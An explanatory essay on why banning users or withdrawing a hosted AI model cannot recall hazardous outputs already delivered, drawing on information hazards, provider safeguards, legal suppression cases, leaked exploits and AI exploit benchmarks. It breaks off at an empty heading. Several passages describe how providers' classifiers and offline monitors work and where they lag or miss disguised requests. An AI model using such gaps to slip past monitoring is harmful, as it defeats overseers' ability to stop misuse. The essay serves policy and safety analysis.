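# Why revoking access to an AI model cannot recall dangerous outputs already delivered

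## From request to ban: what a provider controls at each stage

Most people who use a large AI model use it as a hosted service, which means the model runs on the provider's computers. The user sends a request (a prompt) through a website, an app or a programming interface and gets the answer back over the internet. Because every prompt passes through the provider's computers, the provider can watch for misuse and shut a user out. *Revocation* means ending a user's future access by suspending them, banning them or cancelling the credentials a program logs in with. *Withdrawal* means switching the model off for all users or for a whole class of them.

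Both measures stop only future deliveries. *Delivery* is the moment when an output reaches a device or person the provider does not control. A banned user gets no further answers but keeps the ones already received. This hardly matters for nearly all answers, but it matters a great deal for a *hazardous output*, which is text, code or data from an AI model that would materially help someone cause serious harm. One example is a working exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner does not permit.

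A provider can revoke access only to a model it hosts. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run it on their own machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights once they are released, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can centrally monitor or moderate their use. A provider that hosts its model releases only the outputs, so the recall problem is limited to the answers it has already delivered.

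### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several modes by which information carries risk from one person to another, three of which apply directly to AI outputs.

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody draws attention to facts that are already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find the most effective one, and anyone who points to a promising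 area shortens that search. Bostrom's example is a society that focuses its public concern on defending against viral attacks, which signals to its enemies that viral weapons deserve a closer look than conventional explosives.

A hosted model can deliver all three kinds of hazard, but a provider probably has a better chance of stopping some than others. A blueprint is long and has a recognisable form, so a filter has plenty to detect. An idea may take only one sentence, which gives a filter less to work with. With an attention hazard, each fact in the answer may be harmless and printed in textbooks, and the harm comes from which facts are selected.

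### One answer, from Monday to Wednesday

The following timeline is invented. It follows one hazardous output that gets past the provider's filters.

| Clock time | Event | What the provider can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00:00 | The prompt arrives | The whole answer |
| Monday 09:00:01 | An input filter scores the prompt and lets it through | The whole answer |
| Monday 09:00:03 | The first words reach the user's computer | The part not yet sent |
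| Monday 09:00:40 | The last words arrive | Its own stored copy, and later answers |
| Monday 09:00:55 | The user saves the answer to a file | Its own stored copy, and later answers |
| Tuesday 14:00 | A monitoring system raises an alert | Its own stored copy, and later answers |
| Wednesday 08:45 | A reviewer recognises the misuse | Its own stored copy, and later answers |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The provider closes the account | Its own stored copy, and attempts to return under a new account |

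The provider loses control of the answer 40 seconds after the request and closes the account 48 hours after the request. Three quantities describe the gap. The *detection lag* is the time from the first hazardous delivery until the provider recognises the misuse, here about 47 hours and 45 minutes. The *review delay* is the time from the first alert about a user to the revocation of that user's access, here 19 hours. These two periods overlap because the reviewer recognises the misuse partway through the review, so adding them would count some of the time twice. The 48 hours consist of 29 before the alert and 19 after it. *Exposure* is the amount of hazardous output delivered before revocation, here one answer, and closing the account the instant the alert came in would not have reduced it.

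The available controls also depend on whether the output has been delivered. An *ex ante control* acts before an output reaches the user, such as a refusal, a filter or an identity check. An *ex post control* acts afterwards, such as a ban, a prosecution or a claim for damages. The terms come from law. *Lex Reformatica* (2026), an essay on technology regulation, uses them to contrast rules that work in advance with remedies that follow an injury. Bans can cause confusion because they come too late to stop outputs already delivered but can still prevent later ones.

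### Before and during delivery

Until a provider sends the first word of an answer, it still controls the whole answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the defences of a hypothetical developer. An identity check makes it hard for a banned user to open another account. A classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds, checks every prompt, rejects harmful ones and logs the incident. If a harmful prompt gets through, the model has been trained to refuse it, and a separate classifier checks the prompt and answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful.

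Real services resemble this sketch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's approach as layers of trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection and disruption of threats. OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, a model it rates as able to find unknown software flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, given the right tools and access. A provider can also alter an answer without refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company's systems can add instructions to the model's prompt to redirect its response.

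Delivery takes time because chat services commonly stream an answer, sending it in pieces while the model is still generating the rest. Providers can therefore choose when to check it. Anthropic can stop a stream partway. In a sample from Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Handle streaming refusals*, the user's software then receives a refusal code and the text already generated, in this case a greeting. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a different method. OpenAI may hold back the stream for a user who may be breaking its rules while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, the user receives no text. Because the user has to wait for these checks, OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner.

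Holding the stream back is safer than stopping it partway, since a stopped stream has already delivered a fragment. How much that matters depends on the hazard. Half of a long program may well be useless, but a fragment could contain a dangerous idea in full.

### After delivery

Once the full answer has been delivered, the provider can control it only on its own servers. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* includes preventing the user from sharing a problematic chat among its responses. This may keep the answer from other people who would have opened it through ChatGPT, but it does not affect a copy the user has saved to a file.

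The alert in the timeline comes on Tuesday because some of the more careful checks run after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, compares real-time filters with offline monitors that examine traffic later. The offline monitors perform better because they can use more computing power and do not have to keep up with a live conversation, but they do not let the company intervene right away. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others for business customers, has a similar arrangement. Filters run while the service generates an answer, and a separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. Automated systems review the sample by default, and humans review it where necessary.

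Human review makes enforcement more accurate but slower. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. This care is justified, since a novelist or a security researcher can trigger an alert without intending harm. But it means the provider tends to reach its best-informed judgement about an answer after it can no longer recall that answer.

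Review after the fact also needs records, and some business customers arrange for the provider to keep none. For those customers, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests, which its *Cybersecurity checks* describes as errors that may appear partway through a streamed answer. Microsoft may also run automated checks when a prompt is sent or an answer is generated, even if the customer is exempt from storage for human review. Providers probably act during the request in these cases because they will have no records to review later.

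When OpenAI concludes that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately, and it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. It notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. For applications that other companies build on its models, OpenAI can block a single end user by returning an error for that user's identifier on "all future GPT-5 requests". The block does not affect replies already delivered.

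Larger measures also restrict only what a model will provide from then on. This is true of every measure in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which lists what a developer can do about a dangerous model after release: restrict particular users, cap how often they can use the model, remove or filter capabilities, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper covers only models whose developer still controls access, because such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models.

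O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which attackers defeat a company's filters and its model begins giving out dangerous information. The company ejects the users it has flagged, then removes all access to the model, informs government agencies, improves its detection systems, tests the model and restores service. These steps are sensible, but none of them retrieves the information the model gave out before the shutdown. Acting quickly does reduce how much gets out, and the paper notes that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Even a fast withdrawal, though, only prevents outputs after it takes effect.

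### What a ban can still prevent

The effect of revocation depends on what the user still needs from the model at the moment of the ban. Some outputs, such as a finished program or a design, remain usable without the model. Other assistance is *continuing help*, which lasts only as long as the model keeps answering, such as explaining why a step failed, correcting the next attempt, or adapting a plan to a new obstacle. Closing the account ends continuing help at once. If the model is working as an AI agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions, revocation stops any further action that needs the hosted model, but the files the agent has already written to the user's computer remain.

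Hazards also differ in how many answers a user needs to cause harm. A *single-output hazard* requires only one, while a *cumulative hazard* requires many over days or weeks. Each output in a cumulative hazard can still be complete in itself. For example, a project may need thirty documents that are each usable alone. If the provider bans the user after the tenth, the user keeps ten usable documents but has an unfinished project.

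Suppose a second user needs thirty answers and gets five a day, at 09:00, 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 and 17:00, starting on the same Monday as the first user and triggering an alert at the same time, Tuesday at 14:00. When the provider closes the account on Wednesday at 09:00, this user has ten answers. The eleventh request returns an error, and the remaining twenty answers never arrive. If the provider had suspended the account at the alert, the user would have had eight. The review delay therefore gave this user two more answers, but it made no difference for the first user, who needed only one.

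Whether dangerous help usually comes in one response or over many is partly an empirical question, and the answer varies by field. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic concluded from consultations with biosecurity experts that most of the ways a model could add to the risk involve long processes that require repeated interactions. It therefore did not design its stricter protections to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, though the protections often do stop this. If that assessment is right, a ban in this field can often cut off help that a user still needs. The assessment doesn't show the same for exploits, where the dangerous output may be a single file.

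Cumulative hazards, however, are harder to recognise early. OpenAI observes that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, is more concerning. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. A pattern becomes visible only after several interactions, and by then the user already has the answers from them.

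## Why delivered information cannot be taken back

The user keeps those answers because information behaves differently from the products that manufacturers recall. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake has sold a known number of cars, and each car is in one place at a time. Recalls rarely reach every item, but each repair leaves one fewer dangerous car on the road. A company recalling tablets also has fewer to collect each day, because patients swallow some of them.

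Using information does not use it up, so people can run a program or follow a recipe any number of times. Economists call such a good non-rival, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. The holder can hide copies on a memory stick, on paper or with another company's storage service, so anyone who asks for the file back can never tell whether other copies remain.

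A person who has understood an answer can also remember some or all of it without a copy. Few people could reproduce a long program from memory, but a reader can remember a one-sentence idea even after losing every device they own.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) asked in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* whether competitive markets would support enough invention, and found that inventors have trouble charging for what they know. A single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Someone who inspects a formula also keeps the information after handing back the paper. Buyers therefore cannot judge what information is worth without first seeing it and acquiring it without paying.

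Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer who inspects information before paying for it has already acquired it. A banned AI user has likewise already acquired the information in the model's answers. The provider can ask the user to delete an answer, but even a user who honestly agrees can delete only the files and may still remember what they read.

Arrow also thought that legal property rights could only partly solve the problem, because an item of information is so hard to define and tell apart from similar ones. He imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. An inventor who then examines chemically related metals is using that discovery, even without copying anything. Similarly, someone who has read a hazardous output can turn it into a different document, which a search for the original wording would miss. Arrow saw easy copying as a benefit because it lets useful knowledge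 reach everyone once it exists, but it also lets hazardous outputs spread.

### Technical attempts to make data revocable

Rights-management software lets a sender keep some control of a file after delivery. The sender encrypts the file so that only an approved program can open it, typically after fetching a key from a server. The program can block copying and printing, and the sender can tell the server to stop issuing the key. This works on any copy that is still locked. But anyone who can read the document on a screen can also photograph or retype it. An AI provider could show answers only in a locked viewer and close it after a ban, but a user determined to keep a dangerous page could still photograph it with a phone. The viewer would also be a nuisance for the many customers who need to paste text or run code.

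*Self-destructing data* is meant to expire without anyone revoking it. In *Vanish* (2009), Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues built a prototype that was supposed to make every copy of a message unreadable after a set time. The program encrypts the message with a random key that the user never sees. It splits the key into pieces, scatters them across a network of more than a million computers running the file-sharing program Vuze, and destroys its own copy of the key. The recipient's program can rebuild the key by collecting enough pieces, but computers on the network discard stored data after about eight hours. Once too many pieces are gone, nobody can read the message, even from a forgotten backup, because backups contain only the encrypted version.

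Vanish's design relied on nobody recording the key shares before they expired. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010), Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues recorded them by joining the network under many identities and saving the data that other computers passed to them. They could recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages. They estimated that the attack would cost $5,900 a year to run, while Vanish's designers had estimated about $860,000.

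One of the designers' errors was mathematical. If an attacker records each share with probability *p* and needs *k* of the *n* shares, the chance of recovering a message is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

This chance climbs steeply once *p* is high, although the designers approximated it as a straight line. By default, the prototype required 7 of 10 shares to recover a message. An attacker would recover about 17% of messages with a 50% chance of recording each share, about 88% with an 80% chance, and about 99% with a 90% chance.

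Even an unbreakable version would not have helped against a hostile reader. Geambasu and colleagues assumed that the people entitled to read a message trust one another. In their example, Ann sends her friend Carla a vanishing email and has to trust Carla not to print it. Wolchok and colleagues say such a system suits a recipient who is "trustworthy, but lazy", meaning someone who is happy for the message to disappear but may not bother to delete it. Someone who asks a model for help with an attack is unlikely to fit that description. In the invented timeline, an eight-hour expiry would have made the delivered message unreadable at about 17:00 on Monday, 21 hours before the first alert, but the user had already saved the answer to a file at 09:00:55.

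Quantum physics comes closer to a real recall. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) begins with the example of a locked safe. A recipient who returns the safe without ever having had the key has clearly given up its contents. Returning an ordinary encrypted file doesn't prove this, because the recipient may have kept a copy. Quantum states cannot in general be copied, so a message encoded in them behaves more like the contents of the safe.

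In the scheme, Alice, the sender, prepares a series of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). Each qubit carries a 0 or a 1 in one of two encodings, and Alice keeps secret which encoding she used for each. Measuring a qubit by the method that matches its encoding reveals the value, while measuring it by the other method gives a random result and destroys the value. Alice scrambles her message using the values in the first encoding and keeps the values in the second as a test. To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit by the second method and sends Alice the results. If his results match her test values, he has almost certainly destroyed the values he would need to unscramble the message, so he could not read it even if Alice then gave him the key.

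The proof works only if Bob receives the key after he sends his results. If he had the key first, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a convincing certificate of deletion. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes the same weakness in a related scheme, in which a dishonest receiver can take the secret and still issue a valid certificate. Certified deletion can prove that someone gave up the chance to read a message, but it cannot remove what a reader has already learned.

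Certified deletion is better suited to data that the holder never needs to read. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) gives the example of encrypted files that a user stores on a quantum cloud server. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) extended the technique so that anyone can check a deletion certificate for several kinds of encryption, while the encrypted data grows only in proportion to the message. Neither improvement helps once the recipient has read the message, and AI users need to read their answers. A provider could send the answer encrypted and withhold the key until its checks were complete, but it can get the same result with ordinary computers by delaying the answer. OpenAI already does this when it holds back a stream.

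### Legal attempts to suppress released information

A court can order people not to publish something and punish them if they disobey, but it cannot bind people outside its jurisdiction and may be unable to find out who already has a copy.

Both limits appeared in 1979, when the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the United States District Court granted a preliminary injunction before the article appeared. This ex ante control kept the article unpublished for months. But the government had already released some of the underlying information by mistakenly declassifying two secret reports, which had stood on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library. Staff removed both reports once someone noticed the error, but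 when the court reviewed the case in June, it was "unable to conclude one way or another" whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the vital data.

The injunction bound the magazine and its writer but not the rest of the press. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* says physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote a letter to a senator that identified published sources revealing the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Another newspaper printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, about eight months after the first court order.

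Britain tried to suppress the memoir *Spycatcher*, but British readers obtained it from the United States. Peter Wright, a former senior officer of the security service MI5, wrote the book without permission and arranged to publish it in Australia. In 1986 English courts barred the *Observer* and *The Guardian* from printing his material. An American publisher released the book on 14 July 1987, and the British government did not sue in the United States because its advisers expected it to lose. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the American print run reached about 715,000 copies, and shops had sold nearly all of them by October. British travellers brought copies home, and others ordered them from American bookshops by telephone or post.

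The courts took more than a year to accept that the book was no longer secret. About two weeks after the American release, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two to keep the temporary injunctions in force. Lord Oliver, who dissented, thought publication had irrevocably destroyed the confidentiality the injunctions were supposed to protect. In the Court of Appeal in 1988, Lord Justice Dillon called continuing them "futile and just plain silly" and observed that every interested hostile power now knew the book's contents (*Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors*, 1990). The House of Lords refused permanent injunctions that October. The Attorney General told Parliament that the judges had done so solely because the book had been widely published abroad (Hansard, 1988).

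By the time of the trial, the government's main argument had shifted from keeping the contents secret to discouraging other officers from publishing and protecting morale in the service. An injunction might still have served those aims, but they concerned future conduct, and achieving them would not make the contents secret again.

Copies of digital files spread faster. On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group founded by the American law student Cody Wilson, posted the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable handgun. The State Department demanded their removal on 8 May, citing arms-export rules, and Wilson complied. UNC School of Law's *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* reports that downloads passed 100,000 in two days. The government took three days to act, only a day longer than the provider in the invented timeline took to close an account.

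Wilson agreed to take the files off the group's servers, but Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down* quotes him as saying that removing all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard". The technology journalist Drew Prindle (2013) soon found the files on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, with more than 2,000 "seeds", or computers offering a complete copy. The ABA Journal noted that copies posted abroad had put the matter beyond the control of US authorities.

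### How suppression attracts attention

Trying to suppress information can also make more people want it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts often backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and study it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

The example is plausible, but sales figures alone cannot prove it, because nobody knows how the book would have sold without the ban. Some circumstantial evidence supports it. The journalist Chapman Pincher had already published part of the material in his own books, and Wright had given a long television interview in 1984. The government did little about either, and neither caused a comparable international dispute.

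The hydrogen bomb case gives more direct evidence. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told the American broadcaster MPR (1979) that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter into public libraries while the magazine was under the injunction. The lawsuit had prompted the newspaper to look for the secret, but it did not find the full answer, and Judge Warren found the resulting articles too speculative to count as disclosure. The Liberator is a weaker example because the first 100,000 downloads came before the State Department's letter, so the letter cannot have caused them.

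A ban on one AI account is much less conspicuous than a lawsuit, but a user who loses access just after receiving a particular answer may still conclude that the answer was correct and important. A provider can reduce this risk by giving a general reason for the ban without identifying the answer that triggered it.

### When friction helps

Takedowns, meaning the removal of public copies, can still be useful because they create friction, the extra effort needed to find something. The British government decided that banning imports of *Spycatcher* would probably not work, but it did keep the book out of British bookshops and public libraries. Lord Justice Dillon objected that this was unfair because people with "sufficient opportunity, means or initiative" could read the book while others could not. Friction stops those other people, such as a casual reader who may lose interest when the book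 isn't on the shelf, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service from ordering a copy.

Old information can also become hard to find even when no court has ordered it. Websites close, and a shared file becomes unavailable when the last person with a complete copy goes offline. The biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks this obscurity is worth protecting. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), he argues that each new link to a public hazard makes dangerous details easier for everyone to reach, and he deliberately left citations out of his own paragraph on the subject. He also thinks a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard irretrievably. These views are compatible because information can be impossible to recall and still be unknown to most of the people who might misuse it.

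Delay can matter too. Judge Warren accepted that other countries might eventually build a hydrogen bomb without Morland's article, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation develop one sooner. Finding scattered facts, recognising which ones are relevant and putting them together takes skill. He pointed out that only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test.

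Whether friction prevents harm depends on how many people must obtain the information to cause it. Suppose 1,000 people look for some files out of curiosity and ten others are determined to get them. A takedown makes 900 of the curious give up, but all ten determined people find another copy. The takedown has prevented most of the harm if harm grows with the number of people who have the files, but almost none if one capable and determined person is enough to cause it.

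A few people are enough to keep a file in circulation. If 100,000 people download it and 99.99% later delete it, ten copies remain, and any of those ten people can post it again.

All of this friction slows people who do not yet have the information. A banned AI user already has the answer and no longer needs to search for it. The answer may also have removed the obstacle Judge Warren described, because a model can select and combine scattered facts for the user. If the user posts the answer publicly, a takedown may keep it from some other people.

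A user who has received a dangerous answer may still lack other things needed to act on it. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," Judge Warren wrote, because the weapon also requires a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. A software exploit, however, may require only a computer and a vulnerable target. In that case, defenders can best use any delay to patch the flaw before someone uses it.

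## Leaked exploits, and the patch as a substitute for recall

An exploit works only on machines that still have the flaw it uses. Once attackers have the exploit, the software's vendor cannot get it back but can release a patch that removes the flaw. The exploit then stops working on each machine where the patch is installed. How much harm the patch prevents depends mainly on when the vendor learns of the flaw and how quickly people update.

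### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Security researchers attribute the exploit to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years, then learned that someone had stolen it and warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, on 14 April, so anyone who installed updates promptly already had the patch.

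Many people did not install the patch. On 12 May, 59 days after its release, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Europol estimated that it reached more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries, and it forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. Within about a day, Microsoft also issued a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier.

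The NotPetya attack followed on 27 June, 105 days after the original patch. It began in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and, by a White House estimate, caused about $10 billion of damage. NotPetya used EternalBlue, which patching had made less useful. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so it could reach patched machines on the same network.

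The exploit also stayed useful for years. In May 2019 the security company ESET reported that nearly a million computers were still exposing the old file-sharing protocol to the internet. That figure overstates the number at risk, because a patched computer can still run the protocol.

### Coruna and DarkSword

EternalBlue became public in a single day, but other exploits pass quietly from one group to another. In *Coruna* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that it saw three different users deploy during 2025. In February it captured parts of the kit that a surveillance company's customer was using. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same exploits on compromised Ukrainian websites, which delivered them only to selected iPhone users in one region. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put the kit on many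 fake financial websites, which attacked iPhone visitors in any location and looked for cryptocurrency to steal.

Google does not know how the kit changed hands, though it suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. The kit covered iPhone software up to version 17.2.1, from December 2023. Apple fixed one of the main flaws on 22 January 2024, but the exploit for it was still worth using 13 months after the fix, and the criminals were using it almost two years after. They probably chose a broad campaign partly because of the kit's age, since an attacker needs a lot of visitors to find unpatched phones when most phones have the patch.

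The Russian group later acquired DarkSword, a second, newer set of iPhone exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) that several surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups had used it since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. DarkSword combines six flaws, three of which Apple had not patched when attackers first used them. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025 and published its findings on 18 March 2026, after Apple had fixed all six.

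Within days, a newer version of DarkSword was on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to TechNadu's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub*, researchers warned that people could run it without special expertise and that it threatened hundreds of millions of devices on iOS 18 or older. That number is better read as an upper limit, since Google found that DarkSword supports only versions 18.4 to 18.7. Still, the leak gave anyone who could download a file access to a tool that had belonged to spies and their suppliers.

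In both the EternalBlue and DarkSword cases, the patch came before the public leak because somebody who knew about the exploit had told the vendor. The warnings did not recover any copies of the exploits, but they gave users a chance to protect themselves before the number of attackers grew.

### The Williams case

Governments can also punish people who pass exploits on. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, an exploit-developing subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Between April 2022 and August 2025, he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

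Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026, the court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit money, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that his thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, in a release with the same title, said he had received $1.3 million under contracts worth up to $4 million and had kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts.

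The US government sanctioned the broker, known as Operation Zero, on the day of the sentencing. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying that the company had already resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The court could take Williams's house and watches, but it could not recover the tools from the broker or its customers. The prosecution may still deter other employees from doing the same.

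The contracts provided for periodic payments for follow-on support, probably because exploits need repair as vendors change their software. An arrest could cut off that support, but the broker lost nothing else, just as a banned AI user loses only further help.

The Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) calls the eight components *zero-day exploits*, meaning that no patch existed for the flaws they used. Williams's employer knew about those flaws, so someone could have made the stolen copies much less valuable by reporting the flaws to the software vendors. But the resulting patches would also have disabled the tools for the company's legitimate customers. The NSA faced the same conflict over EternalBlue. As Lawfare notes, the Justice Department has not specified which exploits Williams sold, so the public record does not show whether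 anyone reported these flaws.

Reports have linked the Williams case to Coruna, but nobody has proved a connection. In Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), researchers say Coruna may have begun as a US-built tool. Google found documentation in the kit written in native English, which fits that theory but also many others. Williams was selling exploits when Coruna began to spread, but that isn't enough to show that he sold Coruna.

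### How a patch lowers an exploit's value

The harm from an exploit depends on how often attackers use it and how many of their targets are still vulnerable. Over *T* months, a simple estimate of the number of successful attacks is

$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t v_t$$

where $a_t$ is the number of attacks in month *t* and $v_t$ is the share of machines still vulnerable at the start of that month. Prosecuting attackers can reduce $a_t$. A patch reduces $v_t$, whoever holds the exploit and wherever they live.

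Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, each against a machine picked at random, and the exploit always works on an unpatched machine. The vendor releases a patch on the day the attacks begin, and the share of unpatched machines then halves every month. The attackers succeed 1,000 times in the first month, 500 in the second and 250 in the third, and the total approaches 2,000. Without a patch they would succeed 12,000 times in the first year alone. More generally, if attacks stay at *a* per month and the share of vulnerable machines halves every *h* months, the total approaches

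$$H = \frac{a}{1 - 2^{-1/h}}$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All of the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Successful attacks in the long run |
|---|---|
| Patch on the day attacks begin, vulnerable share halves monthly | 2,000 |
| Patch one month before attacks begin | 1,000 |
| Patch three months after attacks begin | 5,000 |
| Vulnerable share halves every three months | About 4,850 |
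| Attacks increase tenfold from the fifth month, after a public leak | 3,125 |

A month's warning halves the total number of successful attacks here. The NSA's tip gave Windows users roughly that much time before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Each month the vendor delays adds 1,000 successful attacks. Slow updating by users does about as much damage as a three-month delay in writing the patch.

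The last row resembles the DarkSword case. By the fifth month only one machine in sixteen is still vulnerable, so a tenfold increase in attacks produces 625 successful attacks that month instead of about 63. The leak adds 1,125 in all. If it had come in the first month, before anyone had updated, the same increase would have added 18,000.

Real patching does not follow such a smooth curve, and some machines never receive the patch. If 2% of the machines in the first scenario stay vulnerable permanently, the attackers succeed about 2,200 times in the first year and another 240 times every year after that for as long as they keep trying. Machines that remain unpatched help explain how criminals could still use Coruna in late 2025. The real total may well be higher than the formula's, because attackers can look for old machines instead of choosing at random.

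Worms such as WannaCry behave differently because each infected computer attacks others. For example, each one might reach three others before somebody disconnects it. If all three are vulnerable, the outbreak triples at every step. Once fewer than a third of machines are vulnerable, each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Patching can therefore stop a worm well before every machine has the update.

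The average matters less to a spy who wants to read one particular person's messages. If that person's phone is unpatched, a high rate of updating elsewhere will not protect it.

A patch also leaves the attackers' knowledge intact. Google warns that groups which obtained Coruna acquired advanced techniques they can reuse with newly found flaws. DarkSword shows how developers can replace a part that stops working. On iOS versions before 18.6, it used a flaw in Apple's browser engine that Apple fixed in 18.6. On versions 18.6 and 18.7, it used a different one. Patching still makes attacks harder because each replacement takes time, skill or money, but AI is reducing how much of these a new exploit requires.

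### Exploits written by AI models

Many software flaws merely make a program crash. Turning one into an exploit that gives an attacker control has traditionally taken a skilled specialist. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work on 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent received the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to retrieve a secret value that it could reach only by running code without permission.

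In results published in May 2026, with common security defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built them for 120. Most of the other models built 15 or fewer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. Standard defences blocked most of the exploits, as they would on a well-configured computer, but the models sometimes got past them.

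The score has risen quickly since then. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports a November score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, compared with 17.5% (157 successes) for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have used different time limits or settings. Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic said that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture what the model could do. The academic test ExploitBench appeared soon afterwards, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

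For a provider trying to intervene, the speed of these runs matters as much as the scores. GPT-5.5's successful attempts took about 50 minutes on average and cost about $23 each. In the invented timeline, the first alert came 29 hours after delivery, long after such a run would have finished. The finished exploit may be a single file, but producing one took an average of 257 calls to GPT-5.5. A provider that monitors traffic in real time therefore has many chances to interrupt the work, but an account review the next day comes too late. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra include monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

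Wang and colleagues ran the main tests through programmes that switch off the providers' filters for approved security research. They also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the remaining attempts got no further than preliminary exploration. This is strong evidence that the filters work against plain requests, but weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker, because the agents used the standard prompts and did not try to disguise the task.

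### Using the provider's logs to start a patch

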